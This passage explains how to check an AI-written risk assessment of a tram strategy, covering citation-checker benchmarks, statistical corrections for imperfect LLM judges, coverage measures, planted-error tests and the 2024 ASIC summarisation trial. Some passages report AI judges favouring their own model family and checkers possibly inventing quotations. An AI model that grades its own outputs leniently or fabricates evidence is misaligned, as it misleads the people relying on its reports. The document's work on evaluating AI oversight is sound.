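The researchers tested AtomCite on their own benchmark, DocCite, which includes the 928 pairs. Software planted the errors and then scanned each document to check, for instance, that an altered figure didn't appear elsewhere in it. The scan eliminated 72 of the 1,000 pairs, including 32 supposedly false references that the document happened to support.

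In the table, the false-alarm rate is the share of correct references that a checker flagged.

| Method | Accuracy: Gemini / Claude / GPT (%) | False-alarm rate: Gemini / Claude / GPT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AtomCite's steps with extracted text only | 84.5 / 84.8 / 83.7 | 40.3 / 36.5 / 41.5 |
| The same with better text extraction | 87.7 / 88.4 / 89.0 | 30.2 / 29.2 / 26.4 |
| One direct prompt | 87.9 / 81.8 / 88.4 | 18.6 / 9.4 / 5.3 |
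| One prompt with a checklist | 88.1 / 88.6 / 89.3 | 19.2 / 11.6 / 11.6 |
| AtomCite with text and image | 93.7 / 93.0 / 93.0 | 9.6 / 9.6 / 9.0 |

Page images made the largest difference when the reference was correct. For example, a table on the cited page supported the claim that safflower contains 78 units of polyunsaturated fat, but the extracted text had lost the table's columns. The text-only version therefore flagged the claim, while the full version accepted it. The gain would probably be smaller for a strategy exported directly from Word, because its text needs no recognition, though charts and complicated tables could still cause errors. The researchers exclude directly exported files from their conclusions.

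At list prices, AtomCite with Gemini cost an average of $0.024 per pair, compared with $0.018 for the direct prompt. Checking the 60 pairs in the invented assessment with AtomCite would therefore cost about $1.44. Cheaper models from the same three companies were just as accurate, at 93.0% to 93.5%, for roughly a third of the price.

The software's corrections need more care than its verdicts. On the planted cases, it raised the share of correct references from 34% to between 87% and 90%, and kept about 92% of the claims that had been right from the start. But for 111 of the 362 wrong-page references, the evidence was more than two pages away, so the software could only remove the claims, even though they were true. Someone editing a risk assessment should therefore search the document for evidence before deleting a claim the software marks "remove".

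### Natural errors and a reversed ranking

In the second part of DocCite, which has no planted errors, six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered questions and cited pages. The researchers kept claims that contained the expected answer but cited a page outside the list of pages known to contain the evidence, which gave them 2,468 candidate errors.

AtomCite looked worse than its text-only version on these automatic labels, flagging 79% to 82% of the candidates compared with 89% to 90%. Two annotators, who couldn't see the labels or verdicts, then examined every candidate that any of the checking systems had accepted. They found that many of the references were correct, because the list had missed other pages that contained the evidence. The text-only version had scored well by flagging these correct references too.

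The ranking reversed with the human labels. AtomCite reached 96.5% to 97.1% accuracy, and the text-only version reached 90.3% to 91.4%. The text-only version flagged 44% to 49% of the references that the annotators confirmed as correct. Claims about a checker's quality are therefore hard to judge without knowing who labelled the test cases and how.

AtomCite caught 97.3% to 98.6% of the 1,909 confirmed errors. All the errors it missed were among the 240 partly supported claims, so it missed roughly a tenth to a fifth of those. In a risk assessment, partly supported claims are often the errors that matter. For example, a sentence might describe a real grant application but add a postponement that the page doesn't mention. The sentence looks right to a checker because most of it is on the page.

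The false-alarm rate on the confirmed references was about 5% with Gemini and Claude but 12.3% with GPT. One of GPT's false alarms was on a claim that a whole document related to Youngstown State University, with a reference to the first page. The letterhead supported the claim, but nothing on the page described the document as a whole. Risk assessments contain many such claims. For example, "The strategy has no fallback if the grant fails (p. 31)" is a claim about all 50 pages, so a checker that looks only at page 31 can't confirm it.

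DocCite doesn't show how often ordinary page references are wrong. Depending on the model, 44.7% to 61.2% of the cited claims containing the expected answer became candidate errors, but the researchers assembled this pool to collect errors. They counted any cited page missing from an incomplete list as a candidate error, and the audit confirmed only 77% of the candidates. The documents were mostly scans. CiteVQA's page-finding rates of around 90% remain the better guide for a model given a whole PDF. Every claim in the DocCite pool contains the right answer, so the pool covers wrong pages and partial support. Invented claims and altered figures occur only among the planted cases.

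### A test on policy reports

A strategy document contains many conditions, forecasts and opinions, which are harder to judge than a name on a form. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of claims about policy research published by RAND, the American research organisation where they work. The systems they tested had to place each claim in one of six categories of truthfulness, which distinguish, among other things, unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences and conflicting opinions. Overall accuracy was between 48% and 54%.

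RAND's summary refers to the systems only as baseline configurations. Pascal's newsletter post *The Mirage of Grounded AI*, which was written by ChatGPT, identifies three. According to this secondary account, a system that searched the reports and passed excerpts to a model scored 48%. A model that received the long text directly scored 53%, and GraphRAG, which first maps the people, things and relationships in the documents, scored 54%. The benchmark reportedly contains 240 claims from 14 reports. The post doesn't name the models used in the three systems, so readers can't tell from it how much newer models would improve the scores.

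The same post reports 75% to 80% accuracy when the six categories were reduced to true and false. If that is right, the systems could usually distinguish true claims from false ones but often misjudged how true or false a claim was. In the post's example, a claim listed several effects of stress on teachers and called all of them statistically significant. One was not, so the expert rated the claim partly true, but GraphRAG classified it as true. AtomCite made the same kind of error.

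These results suggest that a checker's labels such as "partly supported" or "inferred" are less reliable than its basic verdict. They shouldn't be compared directly with AtomCite's 93%, because choosing among six categories is harder than deciding yes or no. Abdurahaman and colleagues also tried to generate the test claims automatically, but the systems struggled to produce complex ones, so a benchmark written entirely by a model may be too easy.

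### Correcting for an imperfect checker

Suppose 6 of the 60 pairs in the invented assessment are wrong and the reader runs a checker that performs about as well as AtomCite did on the planted errors. It flags 94.5% of wrong pairs (its detection rate) and 9.6% of correct ones (its false-alarm rate), so it should flag on average 5.7 of the 6 wrong pairs and 5.2 of the 54 correct ones. Nearly half of its roughly 11 flags would be false because there are nine times as many correct pairs as wrong ones, even though the checker classifies more than 90% of the pairs correctly.

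The next table applies rates from the planted cases to the same assessment. The figures are averages, so they include fractions.

| Checker | Wrong pairs flagged (of 6) | Correct pairs flagged (of 54) | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtomCite | 5.7 | 5.2 | 10.9 |
| One direct prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.1 | 2.9 | 8.0 |
| One direct prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 9.7 |
| AtomCite's steps, text only, Gemini | 5.8 | 21.8 | 27.6 |

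Prompting GPT directly produces fewer mistakes here than AtomCite, although AtomCite did better on the benchmark. Two-thirds of the benchmark's pairs were wrong, which favors a strict checker, but only a tenth are wrong here. A reader who opens every flagged page may still prefer AtomCite, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes to check, while a missed error stays in the assessment. Even at AtomCite's rates, there is a 29% chance that at least one of the six errors is missed, assuming that misses are independent.

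For a list of 60, reading the 11 flagged pages is the obvious next step. With thousands of pairs that may be impractical, and the raw share of flags is a poor estimate of the error rate. In the example it is 18.1%, almost twice the true 10%. The share consists of two parts:

flagged share = detection rate × error rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − error rate)

Solving for the error rate gives:

error rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

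With the numbers from the example, this is (0.181 − 0.096) / (0.945 − 0.096) = 0.085 / 0.849, or 10%. Epidemiologists call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for models used as judges.

The result is only as accurate as the two rates. If the checker flags 11 of the 60 pairs, AtomCite's rates on planted errors give an estimate that 10.3% of the pairs are wrong. Its rates on natural errors give 14% for Claude and 7% for GPT. The estimated number of wrong pairs therefore ranges from about four to eight, depending on which published rates the reader uses.

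*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the rates from cases that people have labelled. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, a model decided which pairs of review points were similar. It recognised 61 of the 70 pairs that people had labelled similar and 91 of the 94 they had labelled dissimilar. The researchers used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs came from two human reviews, so the researchers had to assume that the rates applied to such pairs too. Using AtomCite's rates for a strategy document requires a bigger assumption, because they come from scanned business papers and a strategy document contains a different kind of text and claim.

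The formula also becomes unstable when a checker flags correct pairs nearly as often as wrong ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two rates. In the example, that gap is 85 percentage points for AtomCite and 57 for the text-only version, and the smaller gap alone more than doubles the variance. If a checker with AtomCite's rates flagged only 4 of the 60 pairs, the formula would give a negative error rate. A negative result can occur by chance in a small list, or because the assumed false-alarm rate is too high for the document.

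A weak checker that flags nothing provides no reassurance. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of models that monitor automated customer transactions, the judge recognised only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. A near-zero flag rate from such a judge is compatible with almost any true error rate.

### Errors that the model and the checker share

These calculations assume that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to those of the model that wrote the assessment. If both misread a budget table in the same way, the checker will accept the first model's errors, and its detection rate will be lower than the published one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern on multiple-choice questions. Models acting as judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves, and the effect was strongest for models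 from the same provider.

The evidence is milder for page references. Qian and colleagues had each family of models check its own errors and those of the other families. Claude's detection rate was 4 to 6 points lower on errors made by Claude models, while GPT showed no gap. Errors by Gemini models were the hardest for every checker to detect, so the difficulty depended more on which family made the error than on which one checked it. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews similar research on models that grade texts. In one study, judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Another found self-preference when models were asked about style but none when they were asked about facts in supplied documents, which is much closer to checking a claim against a page.

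A lenient checker accepts many errors from every model, which can look like favouritism towards its own. To tell leniency from favouritism, *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical image questions, uses answers already known to be wrong and hides which model wrote them. It compares how often each model accepts its own errors with how often it accepts those of other models. A company that produces many assessments could run the same comparison using errors it has confirmed in them.

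Using a second model family seems to help, although it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the difference between the models. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of them, and one review by Claude plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, which may have been the stronger reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a different developer, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The experiment has only one author and tested general review, so it is better evidence for choosing a strong checker from another company than for any particular figure.

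When two checkers from different companies both accept a reference, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both can be wrong. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 cited statements. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with the human labels.

Even different models can make the same error if they are given the same faulty input. If a program extracts the strategy's text once and passes it to both the model and the checker, a budget chart lost in the extraction is missing for both. Giving the checker images of the original pages removes this source of error. The reader can also ask the checker to quote the words that decided each verdict, then run an exact search for them in the strategy. This at least exposes any quotation the checker made up.

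## Risks the assessment leaves out

Even if all 60 claim–page pairs in the invented assessment are correct, the list still leaves out the fact that the lease on the only tram depot ends before the new trams arrive (p. 44). Checking references can't reveal this omission, because every check starts from an entry on the list. To find missing risks, someone has to look for risks in the strategy and check whether they are on the list.

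If a reader deletes a true claim about a risk because its page number is wrong, and no other entry covers that risk, the assessment becomes less complete even though a larger share of its citations are now correct.

### Coverage with and without weights

The invented assessment covers 15 of 25 important risks, or 60%, but this figure gives the depot lease and a minor staffing gap equal weight. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) propose a measure of coverage that gives important items more weight. They designed it for the facts that a language model's long answers should contain, but it works equally well for risks.

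A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for its relevance to the question and again for how central it is to the topic. The researchers convert both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 by subtracting 1 and dividing by 4, then combine them into one weight. A fact with the lowest rating on both scales therefore counts for nothing. The score is:

weighted coverage = total weight of the items included / total weight of all the items

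Suppose that 5 of the 25 risks in the invented strategy are grave and get a 5 on both scales, which gives each a weight of 1. The other 20 get a 2 on both and weigh 0.25 each, so the total weight is 10. An assessment that includes 15 of the 25 risks can then have very different scores:

| Risks included | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 grave risks and 10 others | 60% | 75% |
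| 4 grave risks and 11 others; depot lease missing | 60% | 67.5% |
| No grave risks and 15 others | 60% | 37.5% |

With the weights, the list in the bottom row scores low, but the one in the middle row still gets a respectable score even though it omits the depot lease. A single omission can make an assessment useless for a decision, and an average can't show this. Anyone who reports a coverage figure should therefore also name the most serious missing risks.

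Jafari and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and concluded that the models were better at making supported claims than at covering the relevant facts. They also found that the models covered the most important facts better than the full set. The first conclusion depends on the task. On one collection of general writing prompts, the models covered only 4% to 9% of the expected facts, while 20% to 33% of their claims had support. On another collection, three of the six models scored higher on coverage than on support. These were small or older models answering without a source document, so the percentages can't be applied to a model assessing an uploaded strategy.

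The results suggest that a longer answer is an inefficient way to get better coverage. On the second collection, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made 8.1 claims for every expected fact and covered 44.4% of the facts. GPT-4o mini covered almost as many, 42.6%, with 5.2 claims per fact, and more of its claims had support. Asking for 40 risks instead of 20 may therefore increase the work of checking more than it improves coverage.

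### Who decides what belongs on the list

Measuring coverage, weighted or not, requires a list of the document's important risks, which a strategy rarely includes. Jafari and colleagues describe an earlier method that based the expected number of facts on the median number a group of models produced. That score depends on the models it is supposed to measure, so if they all write short lists, a short list looks complete. The newer method takes the facts from source documents instead, though a model still rates the importance of each one.

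Asking experts doesn't settle the matter either. For *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (2025), Lovering, Ebner and colleagues at Kensho, an AI company owned by S&P Global, had financial experts judge whether passages that a model had flagged were really inconsistent with each other. The experts agreed on only 58.8% of the items when they could answer yes, no or unsure, and then discussed the items until they reached a common verdict. Experts have more room to disagree about whether a risk is important than about whether two passages conflict. In the invented authority, the finance director might put the state grant first, while the head of operations worries about the depot.

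The people who will rely on the assessment should therefore agree on which risks count before they read it. They might count any risk that could delay the trams by six months or cost more than €5 million. Two of them can then list the risks separately and argue about the differences. Their final list is still a judgement, but the model's list hasn't influenced it.

Reviewers also have to decide what to do about risks that the strategy never mentions. If a depot stands on a flood plain and the strategy doesn't mention it, a local engineer will want flooding on the list, but a model that has only the strategy has no page to cite for it. Recording such risks separately makes sense, so that the coverage figure describes how well the assessment reflects the document.

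### Three causes of an omission

The depot lease may be missing because page 44 never reached the model. The page could be a scan, and the software could have extracted only text from the file. Or the product could have searched the document and given the model only a few pages. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* measured how often such a search fails. Software that ranked pages by matching words had none of the pages with the needed evidence in its top five for 26% of questions in one collection and 34% in another. The most consistent image-based search missed all of those pages for 6% and 11%.

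Those searches used a specific question. A request for "the main risks" gives search software much less to match, and a page about a lease may contain a date and an address but not the word "risk".

The model may also have received the page and failed to use it. The end of the lease is a risk only in combination with the delivery date of the trams, which might be in a timetable 35 pages earlier, so the model could read both pages correctly and still miss the risk.

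Or the model may have left the risk out because of how the user worded the request. If the user asked for 20 risks, the depot lease could have ranked 21st. If the user asked for "strategic risks", the model may have treated a property contract as routine administration.

A few follow-up questions help to tell these causes apart, provided the reader asks them with the same file and the same settings:

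1. Ask when the depot lease ends and on which page the date appears. If the model can't answer, the page may never have reached it.
2. If the date is right, ask what it means for the new trams. An answer that now identifies the risk suggests that the model had the facts but hadn't connected them.
3. In a fresh session, ask for 30 risks instead of 20. If the lease appears near the end, the limit was probably the problem.

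Asking the model about an omitted risk doesn't show conclusively why it was left out, because a pointed question is easier than an open request and the same model can produce different lists on different days. The questions are still worthwhile because each cause has a different remedy. If part of the document didn't reach the model, the user can try another file format or product. If the model overlooked a connection, the user can ask about one chapter or one type of dependency at a time. If it left the risk out as less important, the user can ask for a longer list or define "important" more clearly.

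### How much document length matters

The pipeline study has the clearest recent figures on document length. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for most of its tests, including 2,325 questions about 396 documents of 51 to 149 pages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four ways of supplying the document. The researchers gave the page images to Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that they ran themselves.

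| Pages in document | PDF sent directly | Extracted text | Every page as an image (Qwen) | Model chooses pages to open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 57.4 | 59.3 | 59.8 | 65.7 |
| 75–100 | 45.9 | 59.1 | 60.9 | 66.5 |
| 100–125 | 22.6 | 56.9 | 58.2 | 65.3 |
| 125–150 | 14.8 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 66.3 |

The drop in the second column is mostly due to technical failures. When a PDF was too large, the request returned no answer and the researchers counted the question as wrong. This happened with 8% of requests for the shortest documents and 68% for the longest. Among requests that went through, accuracy fell from 62.4% to 46.7%. If it had stayed at 62.4%, the failures would still have reduced overall accuracy to about 20%. They account for between two-thirds and nearly nine-tenths of the overall drop, depending on whether one calculates their effect before or after the fall in accuracy among successful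 requests.

As documents grew longer, the service shrank the pages to fit before requests began to fail. Users can see a failed request, but the answer didn't show that the pages had been shrunk. The researchers noticed because the number of tokens charged per page fell from about 2,050 to 1,540. When they sent Claude page images without text, the number fell from 914 to about 60, which leaves very little of a page to read. They also had to switch on the citation function, because without it the hosted service they used passed on the text but not the charts.

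Splitting the long documents into parts of at most 100 pages didn't help. Claude answered 19.3% of questions correctly when given the page images in parts and 20.4% when given the whole document. The researchers conclude that most of the decline comes from reading whole documents of this length as images. It's doubtful that this holds for models in general, because Qwen, the smaller model, also received every page as an image and lost only four points.

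The study's other collection, MMLongBench-Doc, is more relevant to a 50-page strategy. Its 135 PDFs average 48 pages, and none of the requests that sent a PDF directly failed. Accuracy was 54.2% for documents of 11 to 50 pages, 47.7% for 51 to 100 and 47.9% for 101 to 200. The drop after the first group is plausible, but the difference between the two longer groups is not meaningful because they contain only 19 and 14 documents.

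Extracted text works well for long documents but poorly for charts. On MMLongBench-Doc, Claude answered 51.6% of chart questions correctly from the PDF and 25.3% from text that software had extracted with the layout preserved. Its scores on table questions were nearly equal in the two formats. If a user switches to plain text because the strategy is long, the assessment may therefore miss a fall in passenger numbers that appears only in a graph.

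These figures come from a year-old model, and newer ones accept more pages per request. The test questions also had known answers. A model asked about the lease only has to find the relevant passage, but a model asked for risks must first identify the lease as important. The table is therefore better evidence about lost content than about risks omitted from a list.

Where a risk appears in the document may also affect whether the model finds it. *Assisting humans in complex comparisons* (2024) cites 2023 research in which models had trouble retrieving information from the middle of long inputs. Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026) lists evidence late in a document as a remaining weakness, but gives no figure. Page 44 of 50 is late, and annexes often contain leases, guarantees and contract conditions, so a reader with limited time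 has some reason to check the later pages and annexes.

### Reading random pages first

To test coverage, the reader can pick a few pages of the strategy at random and write down every important risk on them, with its page number, before looking at the model's list. The order matters because someone who has just read 20 neatly worded risks will tend to see those 20 in the document.

Suppose the reader samples ten of the 50 pages and finds five important risks, three of which are in the assessment. The estimated coverage is 60%. An estimate based on five risks is rough, but an assessment that misses two of them needs more work.

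The test is much better at detecting widespread gaps than at finding one particular omission. If ten important risks are missing from the assessment and each is on a different page, five random pages will include at least one of them 69% of the time, and ten pages will 92% of the time. The chance that ten random pages include page 44 is 20%.

Risks that appear on several pages can make the model's coverage look better than it is. If the strategy mentions the state grant on three pages and the depot lease on one, the grant is about three times as likely to turn up in the sample, and the model has probably found it too. Lovering and colleagues' definition solves this problem by assigning each inconsistency to the first passage, in reading order, where a reader could detect it. If the reader counts a risk only when the sampled page is the first one that reveals it, every risk has the same chance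 of selection.

Many problems also involve more than one page. The inconsistencies in the Kensho test drew on an average of about five separate passages. Someone who reads only page 44 sees a date but no risk. When a sampled page mentions something that depends on something else, such as a deadline, condition or approval, the reader should therefore search the file for it. For the lease, searching for "depot" and "delivery" would be enough.

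### Planting known problems

Another way to measure coverage is to insert known problems into the document and count how many the model finds. Lovering and colleagues did this with a benchmark called FIND. Financial experts inserted one inconsistency into each of 500 professional documents, 375 of which were for the final test. In one example, the text gives a town's free cash as $32,813,163 and the table below it gives $38,813,163.

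The documents have a median length of about 60 pages, which makes the benchmark unusually close to a strategy review. Each model had to list every inconsistency it could find in a document, with the conflicting passages and an explanation. A second model, GPT-4.1, judged whether the list included the inserted problem. Its verdicts on 200 sample responses agreed almost perfectly with human verdicts.

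GPT-5 found 64% of the inserted problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro 61% and Claude Sonnet 4 39%. Kensho later tested GPT-5.5, which found 76%.

| Type of document | Average length (tokens) | GPT-5 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US labour statistics reports | 10,000 | 87 | 92 |
| Credit reports on planned bond deals | 12,000 | 67 | 83 |
| Quarterly company reports | 63,000 | 73 | 84 |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 52 | 63 |
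| Municipal bond disclosures | 123,000 | 43 | 60 |

For both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the score fell by 2.6 points for every additional 10,000 tokens, or roughly 17 pages by Kensho's conversion. That figure is adjusted for document type and problem type, but the researchers warn that this association doesn't prove that length causes the misses. The models rarely ran out of room for their answers, so they must have overlooked the problems. They also did worse on structural problems, which include missing information that a reader would expect, so they may also miss risks such as "the strategy has no fallback if the grant fails".

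A 50-page strategy falls between the credit reports and the quarterly reports in length, and GPT-5.5 found more than four-fifths of the inconsistencies in those reports. The same rate can't be assumed for a risk assessment, because the models were looking for one specific kind of problem, a conflict between passages. Risks are more varied, and many don't involve a contradiction.

Planted problems may also be easier to find than real ones. Lovering and colleagues tested the models on 45 financial reports in which analysts had found genuine errors, mostly in the sums of long tables. The best scores ranged from 7% to 11%, depending on the measure. In 25 research papers whose authors had later corrected an inconsistency, the known problem was found in 12 cases. The financial errors were particularly difficult, with an average of 19 relevant passages each, so the low scores don't prove that real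 problems are always harder. But they do show that performance on planted problems can differ greatly from performance on another type of problem.

The same method works for a single strategy. The tester makes a copy, inserts perhaps ten problems, and requests an assessment with the original prompt and file format. In the invented strategy, the tester might add a clause that lets the tram manufacturer raise its price, and give the power supply a new completion date that falls after the first trams arrive. The tester should spread the insertions over text, tables and annexes. FIND's insertions were mostly in the first half of the documents, so the benchmark tests later pages less thoroughly.

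If the assessment is limited to a "top 20", the planted risks compete with the real ones, and the model may have good reason to leave out a minor planted risk. Lovering and colleagues asked for complete lists because a model allowed only one answer could have reported an error that was already in the original instead of a planted one. The tester can lift the limit or plant only risks that any sensible top 20 would include.

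Problems in FIND took an average of two hours each to create, annotate and review. Ten would take 20 hours, far longer than reading a 50-page strategy. The method therefore better suits an organisation that runs the same model and prompt on many documents and can reuse the result. For a single strategy, three or four quick insertions can still give a useful warning, because if the model misses all of them, its list is not reliable enough to use.

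### Comparing two lists

The third test needs no answer key. A reader reads the whole strategy and lists its risks without seeing the model's list, and then someone compares the two. Suppose the model lists 20 risks, the reader lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists.

The model found 10 of the reader's 15 risks, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the risks in the strategy, its 20 risks are two-thirds of the total, which must be 30. As a formula:

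estimated total = model's risks × reader's risks / shared risks = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, which ecologists use to estimate the size of an animal population from two catches. The two lists together contain 25 different risks (20 + 15 − 10), so the estimate of 30 implies that about five more are on neither list. The 30 includes risks of every size, so it doesn't have to match the 25 important ones counted earlier.

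The calculation assumes that the model is as likely to find a risk the reader missed as one the reader found, which is rarely true because some risks are obvious to everyone. Suppose the strategy contains 50 risks. Eight are so prominent that both the model and the reader always find them. Of the other 42, the model finds 12 and the reader finds 7, and by chance they have 2 of these in common. The lists then have 20 and 15 entries with 10 shared, as before. The formula still gives a total of 30, which implies that five risks are on neither list, when in fact 25 are.

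The obvious risks increase the overlap and make both lists look more complete than they are. For the less prominent risks alone, the formula gives 12 × 7 / 2 = 42, and adding the eight obvious ones gives the correct total of 50. In practice nobody knows exactly which risks are obvious, and an estimate based on two shared entries is fragile, since a third would lower it from 42 to 28. When both lists cover the same conspicuous topics well, it is safer to treat the simple estimate from the full lists as a minimum.

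Other problems push the estimate up. A reader who specialises in finance and a model whose list is mainly about operations will share few risks, so the estimate will be too high. The same happens if the person comparing the lists doesn't recognise that "late tram deliveries" and "supplier delay" are the same risk. Entries that aren't real risks also raise the estimate. If five of the model's 20 entries are mistaken and none of them is on the reader's list, removing them lowers the estimate from 30 to 22.5. The page references should therefore be checked before anyone compares the lists.

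A person who knows the organisation is a better reader than a second model, whose list is likely to share more of the first model's blind spots and so make the estimate too low again. But people also miss things. In 50 research papers, Lovering and colleagues accepted 136 of GPT-5's 196 suggestions as real inconsistencies that the papers' own authors had missed. The reader's list is therefore a second sample of the risks and shouldn't be used as the standard of truth.

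Even without the formula, the comparison produces a better list. The merged list has 25 risks, five more than the model's. Different ways of using a model can also complement each other. In the pipeline study, three of the strongest set-ups often succeeded on different questions, and always choosing the right one for each question would have scored about 13 points higher than using the best one throughout. A reader doesn't have to choose between lists, and can instead merge them and check the additional entries.

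### The ASIC trial of 2024

The best-known comparison of people and a model on this kind of work is now mainly of historical interest. In January and February 2024, Amazon Web Services ran a five-week trial of Meta's Llama2-70B for ASIC, the Australian regulator of companies and financial services. According to a report by the news site Crikey, reprinted in Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*, the model had to summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. It was prompted for mentions of ASIC, recommendations and references to more regulation, with page references and context.

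Ten ASIC employees did the same task. Five reviewers scored the summaries without knowing that a model had written some of them, although three said afterwards they had suspected it. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* (2024) reports that the human summaries received 61 of 75 points and the model's 35. The reviewers complained that the model's summaries missed key points, included wrong information and made odd choices of emphasis. They thought such summaries could create extra work because someone would have to check them against the originals.

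The scores also included coherence and length, so they don't measure coverage. People were much better than the model at finding references to ASIC in the long document. That task resembles a search for risks because the reader must collect scattered passages and leave none out. ASIC's chair told a Senate committee that the model's summary "wasn't misleading, but it was bland", although the draft report by Amazon Web Services found misleading information in some summaries.

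Amazon's team had only a week to optimise the model and its prompts, and better models appeared during the trial. The result therefore can't show how a current model would compare with ASIC's staff. Results in the Kensho test improved from 64% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.5, which suggests that models have become better at finding scattered problems, but that test didn't compare them with people.

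A broader Australian trial gave public servants access to Microsoft's Copilot. Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence in the public sector* quotes its main finding, a "perceived improvement to efficiency and quality" in summarising, drafting and searching for information. Perceptions are weak evidence of how complete the summaries were, because someone who reads only the summary can't tell what it left out.

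## Whether the risk judgements are sound

An assessment can include every important risk, cite the right pages and still rate a minor problem as severe. For example, an entry might read "The plan depends on a grant not yet awarded (p. 31); severity high", where page 31 supports the claim about the grant but contains nothing about severity.

The open decision on page 31 is a reason to think that the money may not come, so it bears on likelihood and not directly on severity. Severity concerns what happens if the ministry refuses, which depends on the size of the gap and on whether the authority can fill it.

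### The argument behind a rating

Written out in full, the entry is an argument with three premises and a conclusion.

| Statement | Where the evidence is | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry hasn't awarded the grant | Page 31 | Read the page, then ask whether a decision has come since |
| The plan needs the grant | Page 31 for the dependence, page 22 for the price of the trams | Find out what would stop without the money |
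| No alternative funding exists | No single page | Search the whole strategy, then ask the finance director |
| Severity is high | Partly outside the strategy | Apply a written scale and list the assumptions |

The word "depends" on page 31 doesn't specify how much would be lost if the grant were refused. The grant would cover a quarter of the cost of the new trams. A refusal might shrink the new fleet by a quarter if the authority can order fewer trams, but there may be no new trams at all if the contract is all or nothing. The page would support the claim in either case, but the risk would be much more severe in the second.

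The conclusion also depends on premises that the strategy may not contain, such as how long the old trams can keep running and how much debt the authority can carry. A checker should write each premise down as a sentence and note whether it comes from the document or from elsewhere. Two people who disagree about the rating can then see which premise they disagree about.

If page 38 describes an approved loan that would replace the grant, the premise about alternative funding is false and the argument fails. Someone might still defend the rating on other grounds. The loan would let the trams arrive on time, but the authority would have to repay it, so whether the severity is still high depends on if the scale measures delay or cost.

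### Claims of absence

The premise "No alternative funding exists" is the hardest to check because no page can confirm it. A reader can establish that the strategy mentions no alternative, but the authority may have a credit line that the strategy omits.

Even the narrower claim requires a complete search. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of checking whether any paper title at a conference contains a particular phrase. The answer is "no" if the phrase is missing from the complete index, but "unknown" if it is missing from the top 20 search results or from a complete index of the main track only.

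Min and colleagues tested three small models on 5,000 invented cases of this kind, half of them with inadequate coverage. When the prompt didn't explain the rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly answered "no" in 40.8% of the inadequate cases, Qwen3.5-9B in 37.2% and Gemma-4-12B in 76%. Explaining the rule and asking the models to reason step by step reduced the rates to between 12% and 28%. The models still did badly when only the type of source implied that a list was incomplete. On real conference proceedings, Haiku answered "no" for 72% of the partial lists even with the better prompt. Larger models may do better, but the researchers didn't test any.

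The same error can occur when a product gives the model only excerpts of a strategy. The model can't tell from six pages about trams whether the other 44 mention a loan. Even a complete chapter on tram funding isn't enough if an annex covers the authority's borrowing.

A model that receives the whole document can still fail to notice what is missing from it. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original text and a version with parts removed, and asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6% on a measure that penalises both missed and false findings, even though the texts averaged only about 5,000 tokens.

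Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar weakness in eight set-ups for checking clinical notes against consultation transcripts. When a note contained added or altered content, the set-ups ranked it below the correct version 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When a note lacked a fact, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

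Rewording the question hardly helped. The researchers got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. The more sensitive version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the flawless ones, so it still missed most omissions.

A reader can break up the question of whether the strategy mentions any alternative funding in the same way. The reader lists the possibilities: loans, bonds, reserves, city contributions, EU funds, higher fares, leasing the trams, and buying them in stages. The reader then searches all 50 pages, including tables, for each option and its likely synonyms, and records the search terms. A second person can then check the claim that the strategy mentions none of these eight, though it might still mention a ninth that nobody thought of.

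### Cybersecurity scores from models and people

The final step, rating the risk based on the facts, has no answer key, so researchers compare models' ratings with experts' ratings. Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) did this for cybersecurity in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*. They wrote 18 scenarios, each with a question about a business partner's security and the partner's answer. Five models and 50 people rated the risk from 0 to 10. Each model rated every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the results.

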